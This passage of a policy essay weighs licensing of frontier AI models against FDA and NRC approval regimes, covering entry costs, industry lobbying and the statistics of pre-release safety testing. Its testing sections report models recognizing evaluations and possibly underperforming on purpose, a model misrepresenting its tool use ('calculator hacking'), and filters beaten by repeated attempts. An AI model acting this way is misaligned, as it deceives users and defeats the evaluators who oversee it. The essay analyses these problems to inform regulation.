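Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, warns that the results for the 12 device types probably do not apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose to downgrade devices that were unusually suitable for it. Rogers himself concludes that relaxing the rules works best for mature products whose failures engineers already understand, and that relaxing them early can increase risk. Frontier models are much closer to new devices than to mature ones, so although his study is good evidence that costly approval keeps firms out, it offers little support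 for the idea that Congress could safely do without approval for AI.

Being first to apply can be a disadvantage. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first medical device of a new type spent 34 percent longer in review than the next company's version, a difference of 7.2 months. Technical novelty explained little of the delay. According to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, neither the FDA nor the company knew what evidence the agency should accept. Small companies were less likely to go first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among later entrants.

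If AI licensing worked the same way, today's leading developers would face the longest reviews because they would be the first to submit models with new abilities. Later applicants could learn from the leaders' applications. This would partly offset the leaders' advantage in size, but the leaders would also help decide what counts as good evidence, and might settle on tests that suit their own models.

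Approval can also help an unknown company find customers. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical device rules in Europe and the United States and found signs that buyers learned useful information from the stricter American tests. A hospital reluctant to buy an unfamiliar start-up's model might buy it if a regulator had examined it. The benefit is smaller if the license covers only catastrophic risks, because the hospital also wants to know whether the model gives accurate advice.

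### The cost of a reactor license

NuScale, a company founded to build small reactors, shows how much a newcomer may have to spend before it can sell anything. The company said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the information for its application (World Nuclear News, *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*). The application ran to 12,000 pages, and NuScale made another two million pages of supporting material available for the NRC to inspect. Few start-ups could have paid for this alone. NuScale's majority investor was Fluor, a large engineering company, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* credits the approval to more than $400 million in federal funding.

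Some of that $500 million paid for engineering that any responsible company would have done. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) reports that NuScale applied before it had finished designing its pipes or testing a new set of emergency cooling valves. The valve tests then forced the company to change the design during the review. The NRC staff still finished within the planned 42 months, but both the agency and NuScale spent more than expected.

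The NRC also bills applicants for its staff's time. According to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026), the hourly rate for 2026 is $337, or $154 for certain work on advanced reactors. If staff spent 200,000 hours on a new design, the bill would be $67.4 million at the full rate and $30.8 million at the reduced one. The $36.6 million saving is about 7 percent of what NuScale spent preparing its application.

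Oklo, another start-up, applied in March 2020 for a license to build and run a very small reactor in Idaho. The NRC refused in January 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the safety role of the plant's equipment, but the company was free to apply again. A supporter of licensing could say that the burden of proof worked as Congress intended. A critic could say that an established reactor maker would have known what the NRC wanted to see, and both may be right. Sam Altman, who was Oklo's chairman when the NRC refused the application, proposed a licensing agency for AI in May 2023.

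Licensing is only one reason that reactors are expensive. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT used five decades of data to study why American plants cost so much more than planned. They traced more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that rise. Construction workers at recent plants were also far less productive than the industry had assumed. Some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the study does not give an exact figure for the NRC's share.

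The reactor industry is also a poor example of established firms profiting from a license, because a barrier to entry is worth little in a market where even licensed firms lose money. Westinghouse, one of the oldest American reactor makers, had a certified design and licensed customers, but went bankrupt in 2017 because of losses on the plants it was building in Georgia and South Carolina. NuScale's first customers canceled their project in 2023 as its expected cost rose.

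### What AI companies have asked for

The suspicion that AI companies want licensing to protect them from competitors dates from a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Dick Durbin called it "historic" that companies were asking for regulation. But in an R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued that companies that help write the first rules can raise their rivals' costs, and that a new agency would probably favor today's leaders over open-source developers.

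Altman had a commercial interest in the license he proposed, but he told the senators that it should not burden small companies and open-source projects. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published its own plan that month for licensing both highly capable models and the datacenters that run them. Since Microsoft owns many such datacenters, it would have been well placed to qualify. *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied in Europe to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI was therefore asking for a strict rule for future models while resisting one that might have applied to its current products.

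By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Ted Cruz asked what would happen if the United States adopted a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". OpenAI was still one of the leading developers, so he was giving up any protection from rivals that a license would have offered. He may have concluded that a license would no longer protect the company. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that anyone could download, and an American license could not have stopped it. The new administration was also hostile to AI regulation. It is unclear from Altman's two statements which of these reasons mattered, or whether he came to think that approval would do more harm than good.

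Investors in start-ups have opposed licensing more consistently. In a June 2023 essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared AI executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, which others had wanted for moral reasons. His firm owns stakes in many companies that a license might burden. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

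Smaller firms often object even to rules that exempt them. In 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator and many founders opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, although the bill did not require a license and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies give away, and they feared the bill would make those companies stop. OpenAI also opposed the bill. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm became major donors to the same political fund, Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI regulation.

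The claim that established companies are behind AI licensing was plausible in 2023 but fits the events of 2026 poorly. Schiff, Sanders and Casar wrote the recent licensing bills, and the Sanders-Casar bill would halt the leading companies' most important work. Anthropic's own draft would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. Companies could still shape a licensing law to their advantage once it looked likely to pass.

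Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work only where a few large firms dominate, because a regulator can keep track of them and they can afford compliance departments. Officials might therefore prefer a concentrated industry and tolerate high entry costs, even without lobbying from the industry.

### The same license for two firms

Suppose one developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, another has $500 million, and each releases one model a year. A license costs $40 million per model in tests, staff and fees, and the review takes three months. A new model would add 20 percent to each firm's sales until a better one replaced it a year later. The three-month wait then costs each firm a quarter of that increase, or 5 percent of its annual revenue. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what an AI license would cost.

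| | Firm with $20 billion | Firm with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, staff and fees | $40 million (0.2%) | $40 million (8%) |
| Sales lost to the delay | $1 billion (5%) | $25 million (5%) |
| Total, no size threshold | $1.04 billion (5.2%) | $65 million (13%) |
| Total, firms below $1 billion exempt | $1.04 billion (5.2%) | Nothing |

Without a threshold, the license costs the small firm two and a half times as large a share of its revenue as the larger firm, entirely because of the fixed cost. The delay would also cost the small firm a larger share of its revenue if the new model were its only product. It would lose three months of sales, or $125 million, which would raise the total cost of the license to $165 million, a third of its revenue.

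The large firm loses much more money in absolute terms. It profits from the license only if weaker competition brings in more than $1.04 billion a year. That could happen if the license drove several rivals out of business, but not if it only reduced their margins. With the threshold, the large firm pays the full cost and its smaller rival can release an equally good model three months sooner.

A license would also matter less where entry is already expensive. A $40 million license would add 4 percent to the spending of a company that has put $1 billion into AI development, the FRONTIER Act's figure for a large developer. But training is getting cheaper, and at the rate Narayanan and Kapoor cited, the license would within seven years cost more than training the same model. If the law never raised its computing threshold, the license would by then be a serious barrier to small companies building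 models far behind the frontier.

### Remedies for small developers

A size threshold is the most complete way to spare small firms the burden of licensing, but it also leaves their customers and everyone else without its protection. A company with $500 million in revenue can train a dangerous model. Lawsuits are a weak substitute for licensing because a small firm can escape a large judgment by going bankrupt. Rogers found that after the FDA moved devices to its least regulated category, safety improved mostly at larger companies, which had more to lose in court.

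A revenue threshold also penalizes growth. In the example, a firm whose revenue rose from just below $1 billion to just above it would face a cost of about $90 million ($40 million for the license and $50 million in delayed sales). It might instead split in two or sell itself to a larger company. Congress could phase in the requirements as a company grows, or base the threshold on a model's abilities and help small firms pay in other ways.

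Fee waivers are easy to administer but usually cover the smallest part of the cost. The FDA waives the fee on a small company's first drug application, which saves it more than $4 million, but the company still has to pay for its trials. The NRC has limited its rate, and its 2026 rule also sets fixed caps on its service fees, so applicants know in advance the most they could owe. Direct subsidies like NuScale's can cover much more, but officials then have to choose which newcomers deserve them.

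Shared testing would reduce the fixed cost itself. Suppose $30 million of the $40 million goes to developing tests and $10 million to running them. If 20 applicants a year each developed and ran their own tests, they would spend $800 million in total. If the government developed the tests once for everyone, the total would be $230 million, and the small firm would pay 2 percent of its revenue instead of 8. The government's $30 million would be three times the current annual budget of its AI testing center. S. 2938 would go further by having the government run the tests too.

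Stern examined nine types of medical device for which the FDA had issued formal guidance on what an application should contain, and found that later applicants' approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. An AI agency could publish its criteria before accepting applications, and publish parts of successful applications afterwards, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. It could also offer a shorter review, similar to the FDA's procedure for Class II devices, to models no more capable than one it had already approved. But a shorter review would help companies that follow the leaders more than newcomers trying to overtake them. The Institute of Medicine has also criticized the device procedure as too weak to ensure safety.

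Deadlines help every applicant, but they can widen the relative gap between large and small firms. If the review in the example took 45 days instead of 90, the large firm's total cost would fall from 5.2 to 2.7 percent of its revenue, and the small firm's from 13 to 10.5 percent. As a share of revenue, the small firm's cost would then be almost four times the large firm's, up from 2.5 times. A firm with a single product would gain the most, since its cost would fall from 33 to about 20 percent of revenue. Deadlines therefore help newcomers more when Congress also cuts the fixed cost and the agency has enough staff to meet the deadlines for new applicants.

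## Can a frontier model be shown to be safe before release?

A faster or cheaper review helps only developers that can produce the evidence the license requires. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let the FDA demand such evidence from drug companies, and ask how many hold for frontier AI. The table applies the same conditions to reactors.

| Condition | Drugs | Reactors | Frontier models |
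|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule | A plant at a named site | Weights, plus safeguards and tools that change |
| Identifiable firms | The company that files the application | The plant's owner | A few developers, but many companies that adapt their models |
| Known, measurable risks | Mostly known, and counted in trials | Mostly known, and calculated | Partly known, with few agreed measures |
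| Observable testing | The FDA knows about each trial | Inspectors can check tests and records | Mostly private |
| Observable development | Hard to sell a drug secretly | Hard to hide a plant | Large training runs are visible to computing suppliers, small changes are not |
| Manageable number of firms | Many, but few for each disease | Few | Few at the frontier |

Carpenter and Ezell think the last column could change, since drug regulators also needed decades to develop their methods. For now, they see two main obstacles: officials would struggle to enforce rigorous testing, and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI.

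### A product that keeps changing

Doctors can combine reports from thousands of patients because all of them took the same substance. Reports about an AI model are harder to combine, because one customer may have fine-tuned it and another may have connected it to new tools.

A developer may sell one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report, covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as two configurations of one model. A regulator would need test results for both, because a biology or cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 measures what the model can do, while the same test of Fable 5 mostly measures whether the safeguards work.

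Products also change soon after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) reported in the change log for Astra's system card that it had revised some of its alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agency that had approved Astra on September 3 would have had to decide within a month whether an always-on agent was still the product it had approved.

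Even an unreleased model is a risk because it can be stolen or used internally. Carpenter and Ezell think a drug that fails in trials poses little danger sitting on a shelf. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the five main challenges for AI licensing.

### Who can see the work

Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the developers are easy to identify. More companies deploy these models, and they may add their own tools and remove safeguards without knowing enough about the model to test the result. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it may never learn who has changed them.

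Carpenter and Ezell think officials could detect unreported training runs through the companies that supply the computing power. That would work less well for fine-tuning, which needs much less computing power. Tests are even harder to observe, because an AI developer can run thousands of them overnight on its own machines, whereas a drug company needs doctors, patients and the FDA's permission to run a trial.

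Bank supervision gives a sense of how much oversight this might take. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, by Carpenter and Ezell's count, and regulators see hundreds of figures on each large bank every quarter. Even so, supervisors missed an important danger before the 2008 financial crisis because their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell see the same weakness in red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, because testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Drug researchers, by contrast, know from long experience to check for liver damage.

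### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a known danger is hard to rule out if it is rare. Suppose testers give a model n independent tasks that represent its real use, and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

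*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for early trials of new treatments. Drug-safety specialists use the approximation, which they call the "rule of 3", according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000.

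AI models have far more users than most drugs have patients. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The table assumes one billion queries a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
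| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Showing that a model's failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does. If the software that checks the answers catches only half the failures, the number of trials needed doubles. If an update might have changed the failure rate, the developer has to start testing again.

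Three million short conversations at 10 cents each would cost $300,000, which is affordable. The same number of agent tasks at $10 each would cost $30 million, and no one could run three million trials in which novices try to make a virus. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers search for the prompts most likely to work, so a clean record with ordinary users is weak evidence that a model will withstand attacks.

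OpenAI has come closest to testing models on ordinary use at this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write it. They then compared the rate of misbehavior in these replies with the rate after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehavior, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking" by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

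Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Such a failure would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once.

Jones and colleagues tried to get around the limit by extrapolating. A prompt that a model refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and testers can estimate that probability for each prompt. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the set of prompts grows, so testers can use a small set to estimate the highest probability in a larger one. For requests for help with dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the prompts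 used after release come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt.

These forecasts cover only kinds of misbehavior that someone has already named. Williams and colleagues also used software to search simulated conversations for new kinds, and found that the search would have caught calculator hacking before release. But a developer still has to decide when it has searched enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. In records of real coding sessions, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10 percent. That is a useful rule for deciding when to stop testing a coding assistant, but it is very far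 from ruling out a one-in-a-million disaster, and it counts a trivial new bug the same as a catastrophic one.

### Accident paths and safety cases

Reactor regulators face the same statistical problem. Showing from experience alone that serious core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would require a hundred identical reactors to run for 300 years without an accident. Probabilistic risk assessment avoids that wait by combining the failure rates of separate parts along each path to an accident.

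The equivalent for AI would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It would begin with a specific harm. To culture a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, for example, a novice would have to get past the safeguards, receive correct instructions, obtain the materials and carry out the laboratory work. The developer would need evidence that at least one of these steps would stop nearly everyone, and would have to explain how it had looked for other ways to cause the same harm.

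*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models become more capable.

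Engineers have begun adapting other methods from older industries. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies failure analysis to AI at four levels, from single components to networks of systems and the organizations that govern them. It concludes that established reliability principles are a usable foundation but that AI urgently needs new measurements and safety guardrails.

It is harder to show that a frontier model is safe than that a reactor is, partly because attackers deliberately look for the model's weakest safeguard, whereas a pump failure is usually an accident. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 1,000 times then has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The developer could reduce that chance by banning users after a few suspicious requests, but it would have to show that attackers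 cannot just open new accounts. A single trick might also defeat both the filter and the model's training to refuse, much as one fire can disable two pumps.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The closest thing to a clinical trial of a danger from frontier AI took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

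Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organizers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy.

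| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

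A developer could not have used this trial to prove that its model was safe. So few people completed the core tasks that the true effect of AI could have been anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A government with the burden of proof could not have used the trial to show that the models were dangerous either.

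A license would have to specify how large an increase in success is acceptable. Suppose 6 percent of novices succeed without AI and the limit is a 50 percent increase, to 9 percent. Even if the model made no difference, a trial would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase above the limit. The total would be more than 15 times the number of people who took part in 2025. The eight weeks of laboratory work would also exceed the 45 days that Warner's bill would allow for a review.

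The result applies only to the models of mid-2025 and the novices who used them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, since models and users are both improving. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. A safety case could still use such a trial as evidence about one step in making a weapon. Written biology questions could not replace the trial, because the same models had done very well on written tests.

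### Models that recognize tests

An AI model might behave differently in a test than in real use if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a drug affects the liver the same way in a trial as it does after approval. The model might hide a dangerous ability during the test, or follow rules that it would break in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use, using 746 transcripts drawn from both. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50 percent. The scores ranged from 76 to 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These results show that models can recognize tests when asked, but they don't establish that models act on that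 knowledge.

Tests made from real conversations are much harder for models to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. It labeled their simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones.

They also adapted the method to internal use, which release licenses usually miss, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage they wanted to predict, so they had another model imitate the responses of files and software tools. When that model had enough information about the original session, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5 percent of the time, almost the same rate as guessing. A regulator could ask for such a simulation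 before a company gives a new model to its own staff.

Reading a model's written reasoning can also reveal whether it suspects a test or is trying to deceive someone, but this check may be getting weaker. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra's system card documents a decline in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment.

### What system cards can support

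Developers publish their test results in system cards and compare them with thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said that the model's early test results were so strong that it could not rule out this level. By the launch, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). These protections include stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

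A license that required a model to lack this ability would have kept Astra off the market. One that required adequate safeguards might have allowed it, but officials would have had to judge the safeguards instead of the model's abilities. A statute therefore has to specify which of the two it requires.

Some conclusions in system cards are much less precise. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low rather than very low". Anthropic changed the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Neither "low" nor "very low" gives a regulator the probability of safety that the decision rule for release requires.

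The biology section of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists work by expert attackers, automated tests and two "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. One of these trials covers virology protocols. A regulator could make such results more useful by fixing the method and the passing score before the developer runs the test, as drug companies do in their trial plans.

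### Government and outside testers

Officials would also need someone to check these results. The federal testing center no longer publishes its research, so outsiders cannot judge its methods. Britain's AI Security Institute is more open about its methods, and two of its researchers helped write the study of test recognition. Private groups test models too. The nonprofit METR, for example, examined Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic published their system card.

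Outside testers usually lack a developer's records of real use. Williams and colleagues tried their method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In about 64 percent of comparisons, the public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than guessing but a poor basis for refusing a license. An agency would do better with legal access to the private data, the model's full reasoning and a version of the model without safeguards.

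### What a license could require now

No developer can currently show that a frontier model is safe in every use. But several narrower claims are testable, and Congress could require evidence for some or all of them.

| Claim | Evidence a developer could supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are secure against thieves of a stated skill | Inspections and attempted break-ins by outside experts | Little assurance against the most capable governments |
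| The model lacks a named dangerous ability | Clear failure at relevant tasks, with tools and without safeguards | The model may underperform on purpose, or gain the ability later |
| The safeguards withstand a stated amount of effort | Results from experts who attack them for a fixed number of hours | Somebody may find a new trick after release |
| A known misbehavior is rare in ordinary use | Simulated deployment, checked against real use after release | Forecasts can be badly wrong, and disasters may be too rare to appear |
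| The model is no more dangerous than an approved one | The same tests on both models | The new model may have dangers that the tests do not cover |
| The developer can detect misuse and shut the model down | Drills and inspection of its monitoring records | No help once people have copied the weights |

The security of model weights is the best candidate. It depends on buildings, computers and staff, which inspectors already know how to examine, and it stays relevant when the model changes. It also protects against theft before release. RAND, a research organization, has described five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. A statute could require a particular level for each class of model.

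Testers can also show that many models lack a specific ability, because this takes far fewer trials than ruling out a rare failure. If a model fails all 60 attempts at a hacking task, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is about 5 percent. That might be low enough for a task that takes weeks in a laboratory, but not for an attack that software can repeat thousands of times an hour. Testers would also have to give the model good tools and try fine-tuning it, since an attacker would do both.

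For a model like Astra, which has the dangerous ability, the license would have to depend on the safeguards and on who gets access. Officials could approve it for vetted customers first and require a new test when the developer adds an agent or widens access. They could not honestly certify that the chance of disaster is one in a million. If a statute demanded such a figure, or simply required proof that a model is "safe", officials would have to either refuse every frontier model or accept weaker evidence than the law appeared to require.
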